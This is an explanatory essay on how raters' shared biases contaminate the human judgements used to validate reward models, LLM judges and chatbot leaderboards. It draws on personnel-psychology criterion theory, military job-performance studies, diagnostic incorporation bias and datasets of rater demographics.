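# How raters' biases contaminate the standard used to validate reward models, LLM judges and preference rankings

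## What a criterion is, and how judges come to set it

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so language model developers pay people to compare answers and pick the better one, then use those choices as the standard for checking much of their work. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers select staff, call such a standard a criterion, meaning the measure against which another measure is validated. They call it criterion contamination when something that does not belong in the standard, such as the raters' personal tastes, systematically influences it.

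Suppose a company pays thirty raters to compare pairs of chatbot answers. It uses 90 per cent of their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and holds out the rest to test it. The reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose in three quarters of the held-out pairs, so the company reports an accuracy of 75 per cent. Because the reward model never saw these pairs in training, it can't have memorised them. But the same thirty people made the choices in both sets. If most of them prefer long, confident answers, or answers that fit their shared politics, the reward model can learn that preference in training, and this will raise its accuracy on the held-out pairs too.

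### The criterion problem in hiring

An employer who wants to know whether a test picks out good workers needs a measure of good work, called a criterion, to compare with the test scores. Often this is a supervisor's rating. If high scorers get high ratings, the employer treats the test as valid and starts using it to hire. This assumes that the rating itself is a sound measure of good work. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a National Research Council study of how the US armed forces measure job performance, treats that assumption as the method's most basic problem, because the size of the correlation matters only once there is reason to accept the criterion.

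The employer wants to know what Thorndike in 1949 called the ultimate criterion, "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training", which nobody ever observes whole. Jay Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* gives the example of an office assistant, whose job, done well, involves typing, punctuality, dealing with clients, filing, writing, speaking and some creativity. In Brown's diagram, the measure the employer can get, called the actual criterion, covers typing, punctuality and dealing with clients but misses the rest. This gap is criterion deficiency. The measure also picks up how attractive the assistant is and how much the supervisor likes him, which is contamination. The overlap between the actual and the ultimate criterion is relevance, which Brown defines as the share of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual one accounts for. This definition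 is useful for reasoning, but the share can hardly be computed, because that would require scores on the ultimate criterion.

In the classic treatment, *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists had made validation the trademark of their profession but had given "little attention and less effort" to building a criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a set of teaching notes from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts their scheme and lists two faults besides deficiency and contamination: unequal steps on the rating scale, and distortion, the wrong weighting of elements that each belong in the criterion. Distortion is easy to commit when rating chatbots, because a rater who gives an answer a single overall verdict combines accuracy, tone and length in weights that nobody chose.

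A supervisor can contaminate a rating without meaning to. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates how well that employee makes decisions. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions, so that the test "predicts" a rating it helped to produce. *Criteria of Vocational Success*, a chapter from Bingham and Freyd's 1926 handbook of employment psychology, advised investigators to get their ratings from people who did not know the tests. That precaution prevents only one kind of contamination. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that supervisors' liking for a subordinate was very strongly associated with their ratings, separately from the subordinate's ability.

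How much harm a supervisor's bias does depends on the hiring procedure. Charm has little to do with performance on a typing test, so a supervisor's fondness for charming people mostly adds noise when test scores are compared with the supervisor's ratings. In an interview, though, the manner that wins over the interviewer may later win over the supervisor. The National Research Council judges contamination most serious when the irrelevant influence is correlated with the predictor, because a shared bias can make a procedure look more valid without making it any better at finding good workers. The reward model with its thirty raters has the same problem as the interview, because it is trained to predict raters' preferences and can learn their biases.

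Brown also counts random rating error as contamination, but it is better treated separately because a larger sample can compensate for it. As Gottfredson (1991) explains in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, a noisy criterion leads the employer to the same set of tests as a precise one if the sample is large enough and both criteria measure the same kind of performance. A larger sample does not correct a criterion that is consistently biased in one direction. Such bias is also hard to detect because, as Gottfredson points out, there is generally no further standard against which to validate a criterion the way one validates a test.

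Machine-learning researchers mostly use "contamination" to mean that a benchmark's questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. Deng and colleagues use the word this way in a 2024 paper on data contamination in benchmarks, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites in its critique of language models as judges. New questions solve the problem of leaked data, but they don't solve criterion contamination if the same raters mark the answers.

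### Where raters set the standard in AI

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, raters rank or compare a language model's outputs. Second, if several people judged the same outputs, the developers merge their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, they train a reward model on the results so that it can score outputs no rater has seen. Fourth, they adjust the language model until its outputs score higher. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the raters have just as much influence.

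Raters supply choices between pairs, while a reward model has to give one number per answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the fitted difference in their scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. If B in turn leads a third answer, C, by 0.5, the formula puts A ahead of C by 1.5 and predicts that about 82 per cent of raters would choose A over C. People like the formula because it can predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. But if only 40 of a different 100 raters choose A over B, the fitted difference becomes ln(40/60), about −0.4, and B scores higher, although neither answer has changed. The score measures how the answers fare with one rater pool,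 and pools with different backgrounds often choose differently.

Researchers again use human judgement as the standard when they check an LLM judge, a language model that replaces human raters because it is cheaper and faster. They write a scoring guide, let the judge score everything, ask some people to score a sample, and report how well the two sets of scores match. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of rhetorical style in language models, used a sample of 90 items and recruited 15 US-based raters through Prolific, an online service for finding paid participants. They rated the quality of analogies with the judge's scoring guide, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's. Their ratings also tracked the judge's scores for analogy quality about twice as closely as its scores for fluency, so a general liking for smooth prose probably does not explain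 the match. The raters and the judge may still share an idea of a good analogy that readers outside the US would not recognise.

The human ratings in such a check are often weaker than that. *iRULER* (2026), which tests a tool for revising essays, used the averaged scores of two English tutors as "ground truth", though only 24 of the 96 essays in the sample had been read by both. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used the mean of three raters as its external standard. The judge's correlation with that mean was 0.58 on an image-generation task but only 0.17 and 0.16 on two writing tasks. Overall, the three raters agreed with one another about as weakly as the judge agreed with them, so it is hard to tell whether the judge or the standard is at fault. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) still gives a decent reason to prefer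 people. It makes human ratings its "primary criterion" because LLM judges may share biases with the models under test. The same reasoning applies to any raters who share biases with what they are checking.

Preference leaderboards, the format that Chatbot Arena made popular, use the votes of whoever chooses to take part as the criterion, with no separate check. A visitor types a question, two models answer, and the visitor votes for one of the answers before learning which model wrote it. The site fits scores to all the votes, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula, and ranks the models by score.

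All three procedures rely on what Thorndike called immediate criteria. The Adjutant General's Office's *Study of the Literature on Criteria* (1952), a review for the US Army, explains the term as the measure that becomes available first, in contrast to partial criteria, which become available later in training or on the job. A rater can say within minutes which of two pieces of medical or legal advice reads better. Whether the advice worked becomes known much later, if at all, so the rater's verdict is likely to be deficient even when nothing contaminates it.

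### What the raters are for

An assistant's looks clearly don't belong in the criterion, because nobody thinks they are part of the job. Many differences between raters are harder to classify. Managers, colleagues and subordinates, for example, give the same employee different ratings, and psychologists long treated these differences as bias. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, argue that the differences belong in a criterion of performance. Gottfredson approaches such disputes by asking "criteria for what?" For human feedback on AI, Coyne answers that raters may be doing any of three jobs: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of a public.

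A rater who supports rent control might compare two answers about whether a city should adopt it. One focuses on tenants who can stay in their homes, the other on developers who build less. She chooses the first because of her politics.

If the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgement, only what they would have chosen matters. If they would have picked the second answer, she has made an error, and they may overrule her without further argument. If they share her politics, she has made no error, whatever the rest of the city thinks. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. This approach makes clear who is responsible for the product, even if it may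 sound high-handed, and a company surely has some right to decide whether its own chatbot sounds cheerful or dry.

The designers may instead want to find something out, such as whether rent control reduces building. The rater is then a witness, and her politics make her a less reliable one. Her choice may still carry information, so the designers can sensibly give it less weight or look for people who know the housing market. Adding raters can also help. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as the group grows, but a slant that they all share breaks the independence. Raters should plainly be treated as witnesses when the question is the dose of a medicine, since neither the company's preference nor a popular vote can make a dose safe. Coyne also allows for evidence about what a community thinks, for instance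 whether people would find a joke offensive. The rater's own reaction is then useful data if she belongs to a representative sample, but it is a slant if the designers ask her what most people think and she answers for herself.

On the authority model, a rater's choice is a vote, so it isn't judged for accuracy, and her politics are a legitimate reason for it. Coyne thinks the case for this model is strongest on politically contested questions, where reasonable people continue to disagree and the company's decision affects a great many of them. But he requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers have agreed to be bound by the result, which they seldom do explicitly. A single rater has no such authority and thirty people from one recruitment site have little more, so a developer cannot defend a skewed pool by calling its choices democratic.

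What counts as contamination depends on the raters' role. Under extension, the designers' preferences are the ultimate criterion, so filtering out raters who disagree with them is quality control. If the raters are supposed to represent a population, the same filter contaminates the criterion. Whether the usual checks on labels are appropriate also depends on the role. Comparing raters with gold labels, the answers that the designers hold to be correct, suits extension. High agreement among raters is a good sign under extension and when raters are witnesses to a fact. Coyne argues that neither check makes sense when raters represent a population, because people in a population disagree and the raters should too.

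Developers rarely tell raters which job they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not specify whose standards to use. Two people who choose different answers under that instruction may not actually be disagreeing, since one may be guessing at company policy while the other reports what she likes. Coyne proposes separate instructions, raters and checks for style, fact, offence and political controversy, although somebody would still have to decide how much each part counts in the final score.

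## How a shared bias passes validation

The company with thirty raters reported that its reward model was 75 per cent accurate. Simple algebra shows how much the raters' shared taste can add to such a figure.

Call the true quality of an answer T; this is the ultimate criterion. Let B be some feature that the raters like but that has nothing to do with quality, say a confident tone. The raters' score for an answer is then

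$$Y = T + gB + e$$

where g is the weight they give to tone and e is noise, such as lapses of attention. The measure under test, which might be a reward model or an LLM judge, gives the same answer the score

$$X = T + hB + u$$

with its own weight on tone, h, and its own noise, u. This is a small version of the way Gottfredson writes any criterion, as a weighted sum of underlying factors plus error. If T, B, e and u are all uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between the measure and the raters is

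$$\text{corr}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{Var}(T) + gh\,\text{Var}(B)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(X)\,\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

The noise terms appear only in the denominator, so they lower the correlation. The taste also appears in the numerator, through the product gh. A validation study reports the whole fraction as one number, so readers can't tell how much of it came from quality and how much from tone.

Suppose T and B each have a variance of 1, and e and u each have a variance of 0.5. The raters care as much about tone as about quality (g = 1), and a reward model has learned from them to give tone the same weight (h = 1). The numerator is 2 and both variances are 2.5, so the reward model correlates 2/2.5 = 0.80 with the raters. Its correlation with true quality is only 1/√2.5, or 0.63. A second measure is just as noisy but gives tone no weight (h = 0). It correlates 0.52 with the raters and 0.82 with true quality.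 A company that picks the measure that correlates best with the raters will choose the first, even though the second tracks true quality better.

Developers usually report how often a reward model orders a pair of answers as the raters did. If the scores follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the model and the raters agree on a fraction ½ + arcsin(r)/π of pairs. The percentages below come from this formula.

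| Measure | Correlation with raters | Correlation with true quality | Pairs ordered as the raters order them | Pairs ordered by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the raters' taste (h = 1) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 80% | 72% |
| Ignores tone (h = 0) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 67% | 80% |

Validation can go wrong even when the raters care less about tone than this. With h still at 1, validation favours the biased measure once g passes 0.29, when tone accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variance in the raters' scores. Validation can even favour a measure that is more biased than the raters, because the extra weight on tone makes noise a smaller share of the measure's variance. With g back at 1, a measure with h = 1.5 correlates 0.82 with the raters' scores and 0.52 with true quality. A measure that penalises a confident tone as much as the raters reward it (h = −1) has a correlation of exactly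 zero with their scores and looks worthless, although it tracks true quality as well as the reward model does.

In the model, tone and quality are unrelated. If confident answers also tend to be better, tone is partly a legitimate clue to quality, and only the part that quality doesn't explain is contamination.

### Why more raters do not help

Averaging scores from ten raters whose lapses of attention are independent cuts the variance of the noise, e, from 0.5 to 0.05. The average score correlates 0.70 with true quality, up from 0.63 for a single rater. But all ten raters like a confident tone, so averaging doesn't reduce B. However many raters the company adds from this pool, the correlation with true quality can't exceed 0.71.

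Adding raters makes the validation results more misleading. When the measures are compared with the average of ten raters, the biased measure's correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and the unbiased one's rises only from 0.52 to 0.57, so the company becomes more confident in the wrong choice.

Raters' personal tastes are less of a problem than shared biases. If one rater loves bullet points and another hates them, their preferences largely cancel. But thirty raters' tastes seldom cancel exactly, even when the raters have little in common, and the average taste that remains also affects the preferences in the held-out pairs.

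### Correcting for unreliable raters

Psychologists have long known that noise in a criterion makes a good test look worse than it is, and they have a standard remedy, the correction for attenuation. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of } Y}}$$

The full version also corrects for noise in the test. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) explains that an employer should normally omit this correction, because it will have to select people using the noisy test.

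The correction is exact when noise is the only error in the criterion. If the raters have no preference for tone (g = 0), their reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the reward model with h = 1 correlates 0.52 with them. Dividing 0.52 by √0.67 gives 0.63, which is the reward model's correlation with true quality.

Now suppose the raters again like a confident tone. Their reliability rises to 2/2.5 = 0.8, because their shared taste is as repeatable as their judgement of quality. Dividing 0.80 by √0.8 gives 0.89, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true figure, which is still 0.63. The correction moves the estimate for the unbiased measure in the right direction, from 0.52 to 0.58, but that is still far below its true figure of 0.82. The formula estimates how well a measure would match the average of an unlimited number of raters from the same pool. That estimate is useful if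 the pool's average opinion is the ultimate criterion, but otherwise the formula counts everything the raters agree on as truth.

Personnel psychologists have argued over this correction for a different reason, which is that it can be very large. A common estimate of the reliability of a single supervisor's rating, based on how well two supervisors agree, is 0.52. Correcting for that raises a correlation of 0.40 to 0.55, and the share of variance that a hiring test explains from 16 to 31 per cent. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, note that earlier research put the explainable share of variance in job performance at no more than roughly 16 per cent, while many later studies report 16 to 36 per cent for a single predictor. They attribute much of the rise to researchers' willingness to accept very low reliabilities in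 the formula. When they applied the usual corrections to several predictors together, the combined share of variance explained looked suspect.

Viswesvaran, Ones and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Error Obfuscates Scientific Knowledge*, replied that a science cannot accumulate knowledge without such corrections. Their argument is reasonable when noise is the main fault, because the uncorrected figure is then known to be too low. The National Research Council calls the correction desirable in theory but wants the uncorrected figure printed beside it. Murphy and DeShon (2000), cited by LeBreton and colleagues, had already objected that agreement between supervisors doesn't measure reliability.

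A shared bias would remain a problem whichever side is right about the size of the correction. In the example, the correction makes the estimate worse even though the raters have a respectable reliability of 0.8.

### What the armed forces found

These numbers come from a model in which true quality is known. In practice, researchers can come closest to testing the argument when they have a second, more direct criterion. The US armed forces created one in the 1980s by having examiners score service members as they carried out real tasks from their jobs. The National Research Council reports that in nine Army jobs, ratings of job performance correlated only 0.18 to 0.28 with these hands-on scores. Written tests of job knowledge correlated more strongly, at 0.35 to 0.57. In the Navy and Air Force, the correlations for supervisors' ratings were between 0.15 and 0.37.

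A rating is a poor substitute for watching someone do the job, but the low correlations don't prove that the raters were biased. Other Army results suggest that ratings reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which the services care about but a hands-on test doesn't measure. If those belong in the ultimate criterion, the hands-on test is deficient, and its omissions explain some of the mismatch.

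More direct evidence of bias comes from research on race. Landy and Farr's 1983 review, cited by the National Research Council, concluded that raters tend to give higher ratings to people of their own race, although this may depend on how integrated the workplace is. As with charm, an interviewer who shares the supervisor's preference will look like a good judge of workers. A machine-scored test has no such preference, but if its average scores differ by race, the supervisors' bias can still correlate with the scores and distort the test's apparent validity.

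In the military data, a shared influence is clearest in the written tests. Recruits take a multiple-choice aptitude test to enter the services. If the criterion is a multiple-choice test of job knowledge, people who read quickly and are good at exams have an advantage on both tests, whether or not the job requires those skills. The National Research Council describes such a predictor and criterion as "similarly contaminated". In all 13 jobs with both a written and a hands-on criterion test, aptitude scores correlated more strongly with the written one.

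Noise in the hands-on tests alone looks like a weak explanation for this. The National Research Council gives a reliability of 0.72 for the hands-on test in one Navy job and assumes 0.85 for the written test. If noise were the only difference, those values would make the written test's correlation with aptitude about 9 per cent higher. Among nonminority personnel, the average correlations with the aptitude scores used for selection were 0.43 for the written tests and 0.29 for the hands-on tests, a gap of nearly 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of jobs. Job knowledge may also depend on aptitude more than practical skill does, in which case part of the gap is legitimate.

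The choice of criterion also affected which abilities seemed to matter. For Marine riflemen, verbal, quantitative and technical ability predicted the written test about equally well, with verbal ability slightly ahead and technical ability last. Technical ability best predicted the hands-on score. A recruiter who had only the written test scores would have had no reason to favour technical ability.

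The gap between racial groups also varied by test. Black service members scored on average 0.85 standard deviations below nonminority personnel on the entrance test and 0.78 below on the written job test, but only 0.36 below on the hands-on test. Gottfredson warns against choosing a criterion just because it shows a smaller gap between groups. A written test is biased against the group that scores lower on intellectual skill if it demands more of that skill than the job does, but a hands-on test is biased against the higher-scoring group if it leaves out intellectual skill the job requires. To tell which test is biased, someone has to determine what the job requires, and the scores alone aren't enough for that.

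### When a test helps define the disease

Medical researchers use the term incorporation bias when a diagnostic test is checked against the verdict of a doctor who has seen its result. The problem is similar when a supervisor rates an employee after seeing a test score. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) describes a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting malfunctioning shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain, in children. The study counted a shunt as malfunctioning if the neurosurgeon decided to operate, and the surgeons had almost certainly used the images to decide.

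Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) give another example in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. In a study of a blood test for heart failure, the two cardiologists who made the final diagnosis were rightly not shown the blood test results, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this finding shows only that the cardiologists relied heavily on heart size when making their diagnoses.

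Hiding the test result from the doctor prevents incorporation bias, but the test and the doctor can still make the same mistakes. According to Kohn and colleagues, a test looks less accurate than it is if its errors are independent of those in an imperfect standard, and usually looks more accurate than it is if the two tend to err on the same patients. In one study of 212 patients with severe coughs, researchers concluded that 27 had whooping cough. A bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found only eight of them, and a genetic test found ten. The genetic test caught five of the eight that the culture had found, so its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5 per cent when the culture was the standard. Its true sensitivity was 10 out of 27, or 37 per cent. The numbers are small, but the gap arose because the patients whom the culture could identify were also easier for the genetic test to detect.

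AI tools for reading dental X-rays have this problem on a larger scale. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software for detecting apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33, the standard was a human reading of the same image the software analysed, and in one more the source was unclear. They found no study with incorporation bias, where the software's output influences the human label. But many lesions don't show on a flat X-ray, so the dentist and the software will both tend to miss them.

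One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3 per cent when judged against two people's readings of the same X-rays. In another study, its sensitivity was 47.9 per cent against three-dimensional scans, which two specialists read without seeing the software's results. The first study covered 60 teeth and the second 339, from different kinds of patients, so the change of standard may not explain the whole drop. Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what would happen if software only reproduced its labels. A single digital X-ray reveals about 27 per cent of the lesions that tissue examination confirms. Software with 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity against labels from such X-rays would then find about 26 per cent of real disease. Software that detects lesions the dentists missed would find more, but a study using the dentists' labels would count those lesions as false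 alarms.

A reward model is usually in the same position as the dental software. Raters don't see its scores before they choose, so the scores don't directly affect the labels. But the raters' choices and the model's scores both depend on the text of an answer, so a false claim that reads well can win over the raters and also score highly. Incorporation bias in the strict sense would arise if the company showed raters the model's top-scoring answer first.

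### What held-out accuracy and agreement can show

The company can use held-out accuracy to check whether its reward model has learned a pattern that carries over to new answers. This is the right measure if the aim is to predict what these thirty raters would choose, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to reward quality or tone.

Poor results are easier to interpret in medicine than here. Worster and Carpenter note that incorporation bias, which matters when a test looks excellent, hardly matters in the shunt study, because the scans performed badly even with the unfair advantage and so must really be worse still. It would be a mistake to reason the same way about the measure that ignores tone. It orders only 67 per cent of pairs as the raters do because it lacks their bias, and a developer who rejects it for that low agreement discards the better measure. Gottfredson likewise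 argues that, in measuring job performance, the best alternative may not be the one that most resembles a flawed benchmark.

Agreement between raters has a similar limit. Low agreement is a sign that the labels are very noisy or that the raters have different tastes, but high agreement can come from a shared bias as well as from accuracy. When two raters share the taste for a confident tone, their ratings correlate at 0.80. If both ignored tone, that correlation would fall to 0.67, even though each rater's correlation with true quality would rise from 0.63 to 0.82. A manager who tracked only agreement would think the labels had got worse. Dentists agree more closely when they read three-dimensional scans than flat X-rays, but Alkhattab and Bokhary caution that "high agreement does not validate the label", since two readers can agree about an image that doesn't show the disease.

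Comparing raters from different pools is more informative. Suppose a second pool ignores tone but has an equally strong preference for an unrelated feature, such as long answers. Ratings from two people in the same pool still correlate at 0.80, but ratings from two people in different pools correlate at only 0.40. The drop shows that at least one pool is responding to something besides quality, though not which one. If both pools prefer a confident tone, even this comparison won't detect that bias.

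## How ratings change with who gives them

Comparing two rater pools requires knowing who is in them, and developers publish little about that, though OpenAI disclosed some details in its early papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that its raters covered a range of nationalities, ages and educational backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes the results and reports that 19 people answered a companion survey about how they liked the work. Nobody can match the anonymous answers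 to particular choices, so the survey describes the pool but doesn't show whether the raters' backgrounds affected what they chose.

Outsiders know little about the raters behind most current models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies often buy the data from vendors, whose standard contracts tend to forbid publishing it. Most of the evidence on how raters differ therefore comes from data that academics and a few companies have collected to study those differences.

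### A study of 1,095 raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five exchanges with a chatbot and rated the answers on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Every prompt was about gender. The researchers generated the answers with a small model that had no safety filters, and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so that raters would see objectionable answers as well as mild ones.

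A woman in such a sample may rate harshly because women tend to, or because she herself is a harsh rater. To separate the two, Ali and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average shift for each trait (country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity) and a personal baseline for each rater. With the baseline included, one harsh woman's five ratings don't count as five independent pieces of evidence about women.

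The percentages in the abstract, such as men rating the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, are changes in odds. The odds ratio for men is 0.82, so a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating rather than a lower one were 18 per cent below a woman's. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 per cent of the men would. The table converts all the significant results in this way.

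| Raters | Compared with | Rating | Odds ratio | Share who agree, if half of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
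| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These differences are moderate. Of the 70 coefficients for rater traits in the five regressions, only the seven in the table were significant. All seven have p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone should produce fewer than one that low, so the overall pattern is probably real. Individual results are less certain. For example, raters in their fifties found the answers less helpful than the youngest raters did, but those over 60, of whom there were only 46, did not clearly differ from the youngest. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

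People in the same group also disagreed a great deal with one another. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each answer had only about three raters, so the study can show how groups differ on average but not how any group rates a particular answer.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from two groups, for instance one copy on women's ratings and another on men's. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored what the copies wrote. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. On emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White raters' ratings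 scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These gaps, which the paper describes as roughly three to five percentage points, are small compared with the effect of the training itself. Training on everyone's individual toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on only the majority verdict for each answer lowered it by 0.158. The difference between these two ways of combining ratings (0.084) was larger than the difference between using women's and men's ratings (0.035).

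In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated answers as more toxic than men did, while liberals and White raters gave lower ratings for emotional awareness. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the models' scores, and the human check on it was two experts rating 50 answers, with 85 per cent agreement. If Black raters' standard for emotional awareness differs from the one GPT-4o-mini applies, a model could learn their standard exactly and score lower as a result.

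### Datasets that record who rated what

Researchers need many more than three raters per answer to see how a group divides over it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides them for judgements of whether a chatbot conversation is safe. In one part of the data, about 100 people rated each of 350 conversations, and the dataset keeps the spread of their votes by ethnicity, age and gender instead of a single verdict. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which uses DICES as an example, describes it as treating differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. However, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on the DICES votes and found that giving it a new rater's age, gender, race and education hardly improved its predictions of that person's verdicts, which counts against explaining the differences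 by group.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbots' answers on value-laden and controversial subjects by 1,500 English-speaking raters, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. The raters had no guidelines on what a good answer was, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main finding as being that raters' cultural background, age, gender and personal values all led to substantial variation in their ratings.

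Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these datasets, Community Alignment, at Meta and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. An older public dataset from Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters and doesn't show which rater made which choice.

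A more varied pool of raters can't express its differences if the answers on offer all lean the same way, and Zhang and colleagues designed their dataset around this problem. They first surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, and some of the answers were selected to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. Choices varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned so consistently towards secular and individualist values that they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one of them leaned traditional only 15 per cent of the time.

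If a grieving user wants an answer that draws on her faith but all four answers are secular, her choice among them can't reveal that. The criterion is then deficient, however carefully the developer has recruited the raters. Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for several answers at once "that represent diverse values". In tests with four answers, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent. For the opening request of each conversation in Community Alignment, a model wrote three answers this way, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama, Meta's own model.

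### Predicting one person's ratings

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether raters' backgrounds help to predict their ratings, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the US. The ratings covered the DICES conversations, as well as how intimate or positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were. The researchers trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's four traits, or from the text and an arbitrary number that identified the rater. The arbitrary number only lets the model learn how that person rated other texts.

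When the model predicted how known raters would judge new texts, their demographic traits helped a little and their ID numbers helped much more. Adding the traits to the ID number brought no further gain. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, the traits were almost useless. Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why the traits had seemed to help with known raters. The gain was largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, because the traits identified them as individuals. The model made no consistent gains on people with common combinations, so it had learned very little about how women or graduates rate.

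Other researchers have had mixed results. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which traits predicted ratings better than identity numbers did. But Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, found that a person's own words were more useful than demographics. They predicted how Reddit users would judge other people's behaviour in personal disputes. Their model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 56.0 without information about the user, 58.6 with comments in which users had mentioned things such as their age or gender, and 62.6 with the five past comments most similar to the dispute.

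Mohammadi and colleagues analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people as sexist or not, and concluded that demographic factors accounted for only 8 per cent of the variance in labels. That figure matches the residual's share of the variance and doesn't measure the effect of demographics. Their logistic model has a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 between languages, plus a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29. Tweets therefore account for 79 per cent of the total, differences between individual raters for 13 per cent and the residual for 8 per cent. These shares leave out the average effect of each demographic trait, which the model estimates separately.

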